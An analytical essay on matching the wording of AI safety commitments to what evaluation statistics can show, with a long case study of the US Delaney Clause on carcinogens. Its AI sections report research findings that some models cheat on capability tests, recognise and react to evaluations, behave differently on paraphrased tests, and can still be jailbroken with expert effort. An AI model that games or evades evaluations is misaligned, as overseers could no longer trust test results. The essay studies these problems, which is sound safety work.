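# Matching safety promises to what testing can establish

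## What the words demand and what testing can show

A safety commitment is a promise that something dangerous will stay within a limit. Governments write such promises into statutes on food, air and nuclear waste. The companies that build the most capable AI models write them into voluntary policies. A key part of those policies is what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments. The developer runs evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. If the model turns out to have a stated level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, the developer adds stronger safeguards.

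Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has a policy of this kind. One of its thresholds, CB-2, describes a model that could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new chemical and biological weapons. In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that its model falls short of CB-2. It released the general version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

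The threshold requires a yes or a no, but the testing produced a "probably not". That answer can be enough for a promise that allows some doubt. Many safety promises, as written, allow none, because their makers "guarantee" safety or undertake to "demonstrate" that a danger is absent. If they can't prove it, they can stop the activity, amend the promise, or interpret its wording so that the available evidence satisfies it. The cases ahead raise the question of whether a promise that requires more certainty than testing can provide is more likely to be abandoned later. Competition, cost and politics could also lead to abandonment, regardless of the wording. A promise can have the opposite fault too. Whether a test score stays under a set number is easy to check, but the result may show very little about safety.

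### Seven wordings, from "guarantee" to "disclose"

A commitment's evidentiary bar is how strong the evidence must be before the commitment counts as met. The seven wordings below are ordered roughly from the highest bar to the lowest.

| Wording | What satisfies it | Risk allowed | Confidence required | If the evidence is unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guarantee | The harm never happens | Zero | Complete | The promise fails |
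| Demonstrate | Positive evidence that the danger is absent or under a limit | Whatever the text sets, sometimes zero | High, seldom stated | The promise fails |
| Rule out | Evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability | A stated level of ability | High, seldom stated | The developer treats the ability as present |
| Reasonable assurance | Evidence that supports high but not absolute confidence | Set elsewhere in the text | High, short of certainty | The promise fails |
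| Strong argument | A reasoned case with evidence and admitted gaps | "Low" or "acceptable", by judgment | Enough to persuade a reviewer | The reviewer decides |
| Reasonable care | Conduct that a prudent developer would follow | No limit set | None about the outcome | The complainant usually has to prove fault |
| Disclose | Publication | No limit set | None | The promise is met once the document is out |

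"Rule out" needs the most care. Ruling out an ability means showing that the model lacks it, but people also use the phrase when testers have only looked for the ability and not found it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers announced either that new models had set off early warning alerts or that they could not rule out that further evaluation would show that a model had crossed a threshold. A developer that cannot rule out an ability can apply the stricter safeguards for that reason, without finding that the model has the ability. This step is known as precautionary activation.

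"Reasonable assurance" comes from auditing and nuclear licensing, and AI bills later borrowed it. "Reasonable care" is a quite different standard from negligence law. A developer who takes every sensible precaution meets that standard even if a disaster follows.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows what a "strong argument" looks like in practice. Its treatment of misaligned models is a safety case, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The report makes its claims with varying confidence, calling it "unlikely" that Anthropic's models have strong covert capabilities and saying that catastrophic harm from one kind of hidden misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". It also lists ways the argument could fail, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A guarantee would leave no room for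 these qualifications. Not every developer provides such an argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores the companies' policies item by item, gave one framework 0% for evidence that its assurance processes are sufficient because it found no mention of any.

Each of these wordings combines three separate things: how much risk the promise allows, how confident anyone must be that the risk is no greater, and who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. The order in the table therefore holds only for a fixed level of risk, and a strictly worded promise can be weak if it allows a lot of risk. For example, a manufacturer could more easily guarantee that fewer than one part in ten will break than give reasonable assurance that fewer than one in a billion will.

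The third component, the burden of proof, often decides the outcome by itself. Suppose a rule tolerates one failure in 10,000 uses, and the tests are consistent with any rate from zero up to one in 1,000. The tests can't establish whether the product meets the limit. With the same data, the product waits or gets extra safeguards if the developer must prove safety, but ships if a regulator must prove danger.

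### The zero-failure bound

The best result a safety test can give is usually that the bad behavior never occurred in many trials. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, got such a result in 2026. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which places a model in simulated scenarios as a research assistant inside an AI laboratory and checks whether it sabotages safety research. AISI reported that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously attempted sabotage, and called this its most encouraging finding. It also called the result "not sufficient" to conclude that models will never undermine safety work in real conditions. Part of the reason is that a limited number of trials without a failure cannot rule out a low failure rate.

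Assume that a model fails each test with the same unknown probability p, and that the tests are independent of one another. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1 in 100 and 100 tests, this comes to 37%, so a perfect score over 100 tests is no great surprise even from a model that fails fairly often. The usual convention is to look for the failure rate at which a perfect score would have only a 5% chance:

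(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

That value is the 95% upper limit, or zero-failure bound, which is the highest failure rate still consistent with n tests and no failures. At any higher rate, all n tests would pass less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives an approximation that is easy to calculate mentally. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

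Medicine has relied on this "rule of three" for decades. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the exact form for any confidence level and warn against inferring that a treatment is harmless because no harm appeared in a small trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes the rule as a regulatory requirement in drug safety when a side effect is not observed in a trial.

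If a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the exact upper bound on its failure rate is 0.000998, so a rate of about 1 in 1,000 remains possible. Multiplying the rate by the number of uses gives the expected number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses the same step to turn test results into operational risk. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 10,000 failures would be expected over 10 million similar requests. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but these tests cannot establish that.

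The same formula, run backwards, gives the number of clean tests that a promise would need.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean tests needed, 95% confidence | Clean tests needed, 99% confidence | Failures in 10 million requests at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 | 100 |

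Arguments over the words "reasonable" and "strong" concern confidence, but the tolerated failure rate has a much larger effect on how many tests are needed. Raising confidence from 95% to 99% takes about half as many tests again, while each tenfold cut in the tolerated failure rate takes ten times as many. No number of tests can establish a failure rate of zero. (Civil aviation's targets, set in failures per billion hours, are far below the bottom row of the table.) Testing may therefore be able to support a promise of very high confidence about a moderate risk, but not one of moderate confidence about a tiny risk.

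Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the bound to public test suites for AI models. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. One widely used suite has 520 prompts, and a perfect score on it does not rule out a harm rate of 1 in 174. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a model would still get a perfect score 59% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would do so 95% of the time, so a perfect score provides almost no evidence about harms that rare.

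Kaur does not conclude that such tests are useless. For harms that occur about once in 100 prompts, 299 clean tests are enough, and seven of the eight suites in the audit are at least that large. At that rate, 520 prompts without a failure are stronger evidence than a single observed failure. The tests fall short only for rare harms, which probably include the catastrophic ones. Kaur assumes that 100,000 independent trials is the feasible maximum. If the feared harm rate is below roughly 1.4 in 100,000, even that many clean trials could not shift the odds between that rate and half of it by a factor of two. A well-funded developer could exceed 100,000 trials with short automated prompts, but the figure looks too high for agent tasks that run for hours.

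### When the tests do not resemble the use

Everything so far assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble real use. Both assumptions tend to fail, which in most practical cases makes the product look safer than it is.

The assumption of independence is the first to fail. Test writers usually produce prompts in families, with many variations on one template, and a model that handles one variation will probably handle the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ measures how alike the results within a family are. With families of 25 and a mild correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 clean tests then carry about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the number of failures they allow over 10 million requests rises from 10,000 to about 34,000.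 Kaur treats this correction as a rough guide. Developers could report enough for outsiders to make a better one, but they mostly don't. Across nine public disclosures from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and tests, and none that described how the tests depend on each other.

Resemblance to real use matters more, because without it the bound on the failure rate can disappear. If a failure occurs only on a kind of request that real users send constantly but the test set almost never contains, a product can pass any number of tests and still fail most of the time in service. Kaur compared two public suites with 9,089 real user queries and found the test prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. That comparison covers only ordinary traffic. A suite of attack prompts might differ greatly from ordinary users'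 queries and still closely resemble what real attackers send, and nobody outside the companies seems to have the data to check.

Newer statistical work eases the arithmetic but still depends on this condition. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding the chance that the next input will trigger a kind of failure not yet seen. Testers can track the bound as they test, stop once it drops below their limit, and still have a valid guarantee at that point. However, the guarantee covers only inputs from the same distribution as the tests, so it no longer applies if there is a change in who uses the system or what they use it for.

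The zero-failure bound limits the average failure rate over a distribution of requests, and attackers deliberately change that distribution. They search for an input that works, reuse it, and perhaps share it. A system that fails once in a million ordinary requests can therefore fail nearly every time for people who know such an input. For this reason, testers tend to measure resistance to attack by how much effort a skilled team needs to break the system. A British government announcement of December 2025, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reported that the time AISI's testers took to find a general way around a model's safety rules had grown from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold improvement. Every system tested could still be bypassed. Hours of expert effort is a useful measure that a promise could cite,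 but it does not convert into a failure rate and cannot support a promise that no attack will succeed.

### Other limits on AI evaluations

In a drug trial, what counts as a side effect is at least fairly settled. Evaluations of AI models have further problems that more tests do not solve.

One is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the best it can do. A weak prompt, too little time or missing tools can make an able model look incapable. Medical trials face the same problem. When a trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. For AI, Kaur proposes a positive control, in which testers run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability and count how often the procedure reveals it. If the procedure would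 expose a dangerous model 90% of the time and raise a false alarm on a safe one 10% of the time, a full campaign that finds nothing is nine times as likely with a safe model as with a dangerous one. If it would raise an alarm 90% of the time with either model, finding nothing would not help testers tell them apart. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost none publish the detection rate.

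The most hopeful technical point is probably that better elicitation looks like a far more efficient way to meet a high standard of evidence than longer lists of prompts. By Kaur's calculation, one discriminating campaign carries as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts on a passive suite, for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. The percentages behind this calculation are illustrative, and no one has shown that a real procedure reaches them for a weapons-related ability.

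A second problem is that a test may be a poor proxy for the harm. A biology exam is quick to run and easy to score, but a model can pass it without being able to help a person do something dangerous. Once models improve enough to pass such exams, the exams no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the September system card, argues that Anthropic's evaluations for its higher thresholds have drifted from formal tests "to what are largely vibe checks" for this reason. That description is harsh, since Anthropic responds to a passed exam by running red-teaming and uplift trials, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. But the commentary is right that the final decision has become a matter of judgment. A pass also need not show that the model has the skill, since AISI has caught models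 cheating on its capability evaluations and treats its counts of such cases as lower bounds.

Uplift trials come closer to measuring the real harm, but they are slow and small. If 30 people try a task with the model's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5% at 95% confidence, which is too high to be reassuring when success could lead to a catastrophe. Recruiting more people takes time that release schedules may not allow. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, 2026, and about ten weeks later outside researchers were already publishing tests of Fable 5.2.

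The third problem, evaluation awareness, has grown quickly as models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. Any inference from a test to real use assumes that the model behaves the same way in both. On December 2, 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stated that developers "cannot yet guarantee that these systems will always behave as intended", which rules out the top row of the table for now. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), found that many of the properties that make oversight possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to AISI's report as cited by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow's *Like US models, Chinese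 AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months.

Suspecting a test is one thing and acting on the suspicion is another, and the evidence on the second is mixed.

- Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of a test shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company gave little or no estimate of how much behaviour changed, or in which direction.
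- peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added one line to a task saying that it measured agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's went only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and its author calls it very tentative.
- Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, working at OpenAI, found the gap running the other way. All six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for, correctly or incorrectly, moved the results a lot, in opposite directions.

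Testers cannot simply discount good results by a fixed margin, because in these findings the effect of being watched varies in size and even in direction. Practising on the tests makes the problem worse. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* cites a review by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, in which an earlier Claude model behaved well on the published wording of a test and badly on paraphrases of it. METR took this as a sign that training had overfitted to the published prompts. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, concedes that evaluation awareness could undermine the evidence from evaluations like its own. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. A safety argument stated in degrees of risk can be revised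 in this way, but a company that had promised to demonstrate the absence of risk would have had to admit that it had broken its promise or pretend that it had not.

### Comparing the cases

Eight cases bear on whether wording a safety promise too strictly leads people to abandon it. Four come from older regulation of cancer-causing food additives, air pollution, nuclear waste, and software in aircraft, reactors and cars. The other four come from AI and cover legislation, Anthropic's policy, the policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and promises stated as a test score. Comparing the cases requires the same four entries for each.

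Comparing a safety promise with what testing can show requires the promise's exact wording, including the tolerated risk and the burden of proof where the text gives them. It also requires knowing the best measurement available when the promise was in force. Later instruments don't count, because a promise can be reasonable when written and become impossible to keep once laboratories learn to detect smaller traces. The comparison also depends on who judges compliance. A court that hears a challenge from an outsider may hold the promisor to the literal words. A company that judges its own compliance has much more room to interpret them loosely, and outsiders may never learn that it did.

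The last entry is the outcome, which takes one of four values:

- **Kept:** the words stand, and whoever judges compliance applies them as written.
- **Formally replaced:** the promisor or legislature openly amends or repeals the standard.
- **Quietly reinterpreted:** the words stay, and what counts as meeting them changes.
- **Selectively applied:** the standard stays intact, and the authority rarely triggers it.

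In practice, one checks the text first, then the evidence that the judge accepted, then how often anyone invoked the rule. A promise can have several outcomes over the years. A new standard may protect people better than an old one that nobody enforced, so each replacement needs a separate note on whether it strengthened or weakened protection.

Eight cases chosen for being well documented cannot give a failure rate, because broken promises attract more coverage than those that survive. Suppose 20 of 100 strict promises are abandoned, and scholars and journalists write about half of those but only one in 20 of the rest. A reader of that literature would find ten failures and four survivors and conclude that strict promises fail 71% of the time, when the true rate is 20%.

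Failures of modest promises are probably recorded less often than failures of strict ones, so a comparison of the two may mislead. The collapse of an absolute guarantee attracts law review articles, but hardly anyone records the lapse of a promise to publish an annual summary. Well-known failures of strict wording are therefore over-represented relative to both strict promises that survived and modest ones that lapsed. A handful of cases can still show whether trouble began when measurement reached its limit, or when a competitor acted, a cost arose or a government changed.

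## The Delaney Clause: zero cancer risk in US food additives

In 1958 the US Congress began to require proof that a food additive was safe before anyone could sell food containing it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves additives, read "safe" as a reasonable certainty of no harm. Cooper, the agency's chief counsel in the late 1970s, notes in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks* (1985) that nobody ever took this to mean zero risk. Congress added a stricter rule for cancer. Under the Delaney Clause, named after the New York congressman James Delaney, no additive counts as safe if it is "found to induce cancer" in people or animals. Congress passed similar clauses for colour additives in 1960 and for animal drugs in 1968.

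The clause automatically bans an additive once the agency finds that it causes cancer in an appropriate test, however small the amount or the risk and however useful the additive. The tolerated risk is zero, but the ban applies only after that finding. A company must show that its additive is safe in general, but nobody has to prove that it cannot cause cancer. An additive that produces no tumours in the standard animal study is not banned under the clause.

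Those studies are small. If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the zero-failure bound is still 5.8%, which would be a disastrous cancer rate in people. Testers compensate by giving the animals far higher doses than a person would eat. This makes carcinogens easier to detect but doesn't show how dangerous they are at ordinary doses. The clause made that question irrelevant, which was a large part of its appeal in 1958.

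### Why "none" was workable in 1958

Delaney was reacting to the FDA's decision to allow small amounts of Aramite, a carcinogenic pesticide, in food. In a later ruling on the clause, *Les v. Reilly* (1992), the Ninth Circuit quoted him as wanting the door to such decisions "slammed shut and locked". Scientific witnesses told Congress that nobody could determine a safe level for a carcinogen, so Congress allowed no amount. Arthur Flemming, the cabinet secretary responsible for the FDA, gave the same reason in 1960. He argued that the clause left scientists free to decide whether a substance caused cancer and stopped them only from setting a safe level, which they had no basis for doing. He said the department would ask Congress to change the law if scientists ever found such a basis.

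The rule also applied to few products at first. By the cosmetics industry's count, scientists knew of four human carcinogens in 1958. Twenty years later they knew of 37, plus more than 500 substances that caused cancer in animals.

Chemical analysis improved even faster. Merrill's legal guide to the food safety statutes, *Regulating Carcinogens in Food* (1978), gives 50 parts per million as the smallest amount that chemists could detect in 1958. That figure comes from a newspaper article and is probably rough, but detection limits clearly fell after 1958.

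| Year | What chemists could detect | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1958 | About 50 parts per million | Merrill |
| 1977 | 10 parts per billion, for a plastic residue in soft drinks | Cooper |
| 1978 | Parts per trillion, with the best methods | Merrill |
| 1982 | Around 1 part per billion, for many chemicals | Cooper |

Lowering the detection limit from 50 parts per million to 1 part per billion is a 50,000-fold improvement. This hardly matters for a dye or a sweetener, because the manufacturer adds it on purpose and can leave it out. It matters for unintended substances, such as drug residues in meat, impurities in dyes, and chemicals that seep out of packaging. For these, "none" had meant "none that a 1958 laboratory could detect". By 1980 the same requirement was far stricter, though Congress had not changed the wording.

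In 1977 the FDA concluded that acrylonitrile, a chemical left over in one kind of plastic soft drink bottle, probably caused cancer in rats. The makers redesigned the bottle until a test sensitive to 10 parts per billion found no acrylonitrile in the drink. The agency calculated from the older bottle's data that some must still be getting through, and moved to ban the new bottle too. In 1979 a federal appeals court sent the decision back, holding that the FDA could disregard a truly negligible amount when deciding whether a packaging chemical was a "food additive". That ruling, *Monsanto v. Kennedy*, did not concern the Delaney Clause, but the FDA took from it the legal doctrine of *de minimis*, under which the law ignores trifles, and soon applied that doctrine to the clause.

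### "No residue" in meat, milk and eggs

Congress made the first official exception. After 1958 the FDA had concluded that it could not approve any new carcinogen for use in animal feed. The best-known example was diethylstilbestrol (DES), a synthetic oestrogen that made livestock cheaper to raise. Companies with older approvals could keep selling it, but their competitors could not sell it. In 1962 Congress passed the DES proviso, which allows a carcinogen in animal feed if it does not harm the animals and if "no residue of the additive will be found" in meat, milk or eggs by test methods that the FDA prescribes or approves.

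Representative Leonor Sullivan objected to the exception because tests improve. The government had already spent $10 million taking hormone-treated chickens off the market after chemists found residues in the skin of birds it had thought were free of them. She moved to delete the exception, but the House voted the motion down. Manufacturers, by contrast, worried that the agency would keep adopting more sensitive tests and withdraw approvals it had already given. Flemming had promised in 1960 that it would not do so without good scientific reason.

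Both worries proved justified. No chemist can certify that there is no residue, because every test has a limit below which it cannot detect one. Cooper points out that an exception requiring such proof could never apply. The FDA at first decided case by case, and generally asked that the best available method detect no residue. Then the methods improved, and the agency began proceedings to withdraw approval of DES implants because residues had been found at levels that tests a decade earlier would have missed.

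From 1973 the FDA worked on a rule that would end this chase. The "sensitivity of method" rule, in the form that it had reached by 1995, ran as follows:

1. The FDA uses animal tumour data to estimate the highest concentration in a person's whole diet that poses no significant cancer risk. A 1979 draft set this at one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime.
2. It estimates how much people eat of each food and converts the figure into a limit for that food. Suppose the limit for the whole diet is 1 part per billion and meat makes up a third of the diet. Meat may then contain 3 parts per billion.
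3. It treats any concentration below the limit as "no residue".
4. The company must supply a test that can reliably measure the drug at the limit.

Under the old practice, the standard had depended on what the best available instrument could detect. Now the agency first decided how much residue mattered, then required an instrument sensitive enough to measure it. Merrill expected most of the limits to fall in the low parts per billion, which would be difficult to measure with many of the approved tests. Cooper thought the early drafts were "wildly impractical" for most products because of the data they required.

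The FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked the Justice Department whether this approach was lawful. The Office of Legal Counsel's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) upheld two parts of it. The FDA could reject a test that was too insensitive to detect a significant risk, and it did not have to adopt a more sensitive test merely because one existed. The opinion rejected the third part, concluding that if an approved test detected a residue, the FDA could not call the result "no residue", however small the risk.

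The distinction is smaller than it looks. In a footnote, the Office of Legal Counsel conceded that the FDA might reach much the same result by approving a test that could not detect residues below the significant-risk level. The agency could thus lawfully decline to look for a trace, but it could not disregard one it had found. Two identical pieces of meat could differ in legal status depending on which test the FDA had approved.

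The sensitivity rule is a case of quiet reinterpretation, even though the FDA made the change in published regulations. The words "no residue" stayed in the statute, but in practice they came to mean "no residue that matters". Of the changes in the Delaney Clause's history, this one was most clearly caused by the limits of measurement, because no laboratory could have verified that there was no residue at all.

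### Two dyes and a peanut

The colour additives raise a different problem, since anyone can verify that a lipstick does not contain a banned dye. The FDA had become more confident that it could estimate very small risks. Cooper traces how the agency extended this reasoning a little further each time.

In 1980 the FDA approved lead acetate, the colouring in a popular hair dye, although lead causes cancer in animals that eat it. A study with a radioactive tracer had found that each application added about half a microgram of lead to the blood, which normally contains 35 micrograms or more. The FDA reasoned that feeding studies were not an "appropriate" test for something people put on their hair. In 1982 it decided that a carcinogenic impurity did not trigger the clause if the additive as a whole had not caused cancer in tests. An appeals court upheld an approval based on this reasoning in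 1984.

That left dyes that were themselves carcinogenic. The FDA had found that six of them caused cancer in animals, and its food safety centre recommended a ban. The cosmetics industry took its case to the White House budget office and the health secretary, and according to Cooper the secretary or a close aide overruled the centre. Cooper thought the policy was good but argued that Congress should make such a large change, and warned that a court might strike it down.

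In August 1986 the FDA approved Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19 for use in cosmetics, while acknowledging that both dyes caused cancer in laboratory animals. A panel of government scientists had estimated the lifetime cancer risk to people at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. The FDA called these risks "so trivial as to be effectively no risk" and said it would treat any lifetime risk below one in a million the same way.

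The exception allowed much more risk than the two dyes posed. The United States then had about 240 million people. If all of them had used the dyes at the assumed rates, the worst-case estimates imply about 0.01 extra cancers over their lifetimes from the orange dye and about 27 from the red one. By the same calculation, a dye just under the one-in-a-million line would cause about 240, and the FDA could have approved any number of such dyes.

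The consumer group Public Citizen sued. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted the risk figures and agreed that the risks were trivial. For comparison, it noted that eating one peanut with the permitted level of a natural mould toxin every 250 days carries a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. The riskier dye posed one-ninth of that risk. The court still ruled against the FDA, "with some reluctance".

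The court's main reason was the structure of the statute. A neighbouring passage required the FDA to weigh exposure and other factors for every other hazard, but Congress simply required the agency to refuse approval once it found that a substance induced cancer. The legislative history supported this reading. Witnesses in 1960 had proposed letting scientists approve minute amounts that were probably harmless, and the House committee had refused because this would weaken the clause. As a fallback, the FDA argued that a substance posing a trivial risk to people did not "induce cancer" in the legal sense, but the court saw this as the same exception.

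The judges knew that, under their ruling, a company barred from using a carcinogenic dye with a risk of one in 20 million could legally switch to a dye that was toxic in some other way and had a risk of one in 10 million. They still thought that Congress could have had understandable reasons for an absolute rule. People were frightened of cancer, bright lipstick seemed a small thing to give up, and Congress could always amend the law. Congress may also have wanted to reassure the public by showing resolve, a motive described in the theory of symbolic legislation.

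### Pesticides: the same argument fails again

Pesticides came under the clause indirectly. The EPA set a tolerance, or legal maximum residue, for a pesticide on raw crops by weighing its risks against its benefits. Drying or milling can concentrate the residue, as when grapes become raisins. If the concentration in the processed food rose above the raw crop's tolerance, the statute treated the pesticide as a food additive, and the Delaney Clause applied. In such cases the EPA also refused a tolerance for the raw crop, so a trace of a pesticide in raisins could end its use on grapes. The EPA did this because farmers often don't know in advance whether their harvest will be sold fresh or processed.

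In October 1988 the EPA announced that it would stop applying the clause to pesticides with a cancer risk below one in a million. A year earlier, the D.C. Circuit had ruled against such an exception for colours, but it had not decided whether the food additive clause allowed one. The EPA relied on that gap and kept its approvals for benomyl, mancozeb, phosmet and trifluralin, four pesticides it had listed as carcinogens.

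The Ninth Circuit set the decision aside in July 1992. The EPA had admitted that the government had enforced the clause literally since 1958. It argued that Congress had never meant to regulate pesticides so rigidly, but Aramite, whose approval had prompted the clause, was a pesticide. Finally, the agency argued that a negligible-risk rule would protect people better. The court did not dispute this but said that any change was "for Congress to direct."

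### How much risk each rule would have removed

The evidence for the EPA's last argument came from the National Research Council's *Regulating Pesticides in Food* (1987), a study by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. The committee found enough data to estimate the dietary cancer risk from 28 of 53 pesticides that the EPA suspected of causing tumours, and compared four possible rules. *The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996* (Bauer, 1997) gives the share of tolerances that the second rule would have revoked.

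| Rule | Foods that trigger it | Estimated cancer risk removed | Tolerances revoked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero risk | Raw and processed | 100% | All |
| Zero risk (closest to the Delaney Clause) | Processed only | 55% | 51% |
| Under one in a million | Raw and processed | 98% | 32% |
| Under one in a million | Processed only | 35% | The fewest |

Critics of the clause usually compared the second row, which allows no risk but covers only processed food, with the third, which tolerates some risk but also covers raw food. The third rule removes nearly twice as much of the estimated risk (98% against 55%) and bans fewer uses. It removes more because it covers raw food. About 45% of the estimated risk came from foods with no processed form, such as meat, milk and many fruits and vegetables, which the Delaney Clause did not cover. When both rules cover the same foods, the zero-risk rule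 removes more of the risk, 100% against 98% for all foods and 55% against 35% for processed foods alone.

The case against zero is still strong, for a different reason. Going from the third row to the first would remove the last 2% of the risk but also eliminate the remaining 68% of the tolerances. The committee also calculated that banning carcinogenic fungicides one at a time could in some cases increase the total risk, because farmers would switch to something worse. *The Delaney Clause* (Szmedra and Ferguson, 1991) describes a similar effect over time. The clause kept out new pesticides that were no riskier than old ones, while the old ones stayed in use awaiting review.

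All of these percentages are uncertain. The committee assumed that every food carried the maximum legal residue. It also used EPA estimates of each pesticide's potency, which had not gone through formal peer review and could be wrong by orders of magnitude. It asked readers to look at the pattern and not at the individual figures. The comparison of scope is probably still reliable, because the share of the risk outside the clause, 45%, is large, but a difference of two percentage points may be too small to rely on.

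### The case for a bright line

Defenders of the clause had a reply that did not depend on these estimates. Turner (1998), in *Delaney Lives! Reports of Delaney's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated*, separates the question of how much risk to allow from the question of who decides. On Turner's account, the clause settled the second in favour of elected legislators by denying regulators the power to approve a carcinogen. If a rule allows one cancer in a million, someone has to calculate whether a product meets it, and Turner doubted that anyone could measure such a risk accurately. A company with a product at stake also has an incentive to press for the most favourable assumptions, and a complete ban leaves less to argue about. The legal scholar William Rodgers, whom Bauer cites, praised the clause for lacking the usual ambiguity and compromise of an act of Congress.

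The dispute over the six dyes is good evidence for this view. In 1985 the FDA's food safety centre said that nobody could do a proper risk assessment for five of them, because they were complex mixtures whose carcinogenic ingredients and absorption through the skin were unknown. After the industry appealed, the government referred the question to scientists outside the centre. A panel reported in September 1985, and by August 1986 the FDA was relying on risk estimates as precise as one in 19 billion. The estimates may have been sound, but the flexible standard gave the industry a reason to get the question reopened.

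In this episode, the bright line did not stop the FDA from giving way, and it was enforced only because Public Citizen went to court. Pressure could also shift to whether the agency had yet found that an additive caused cancer. When Congress regulated colours in 1960, it let existing dyes stay on a provisional list for two and a half years of testing, with extensions where necessary. Three dyes, including Red No. 3, were still on the list in 1987.

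### Replaced for pesticides, kept for everything else

After *Les v. Reilly*, the EPA expected to have to withdraw approvals for about 35 pesticides, more than a tenth of those used on food crops. Congress had been considering reform bills since 1989 but passed none until 1996, when the Food Quality Protection Act passed the House 417 to 0 and the Senate by unanimous consent. Senators debated it for 28 seconds, according to the Cato Institute's *Good Bye Pesticide*.

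The Act left the Delaney Clause in place but took pesticide residues out of the legal definition of a food additive, so the clause no longer applied to them. It also set a single standard for residues in raw and processed food, "reasonable certainty of no harm", which the FDA had long used as its general test for additives. The committee report explained this standard as a lifetime cancer risk of no more than one in a million, and the Act added a tenfold safety margin for infants and children.

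This formal replacement strengthened protection in some places and weakened it in others. Carcinogens that concentrate in processed food could now stay on the market if the risk was low enough. Raw food, where the National Research Council had found much of the risk, came under a stricter test than before. Contemporaries disagreed about the net effect. One environmental group complained that the 35 pesticides would stay in use, while the Cato Institute warned that the Act could drive more than half of all agricultural pesticides off the market.

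A companion bill would have introduced a negligible-risk standard for food, colour and feed additives as well, but it never came to a vote in committee. The same Congress therefore treated almost identical wording in opposite ways, which is hard to explain by the wording alone. Cost is probably the better explanation, because strict enforcement threatened dozens of pesticides that farmers relied on, while the loss of a dye mostly hurt its makers.

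The surviving clause still has force, as the case of Red No. 3 shows. According to Akin Gump's *In Waning Days of the Current Administration, FDA Announces Red No. 3 Ban* (2025), the dye had been on the government's approved list since 1907. By 1987 the FDA had evidence of a statistically significant increase in tumours in rats. The agency told the D.C. Circuit that it needed more time, because the dye might cause the tumours only indirectly, through its effect on the thyroid gland. If so, there might be a dose with no effect. The court declined to intervene.

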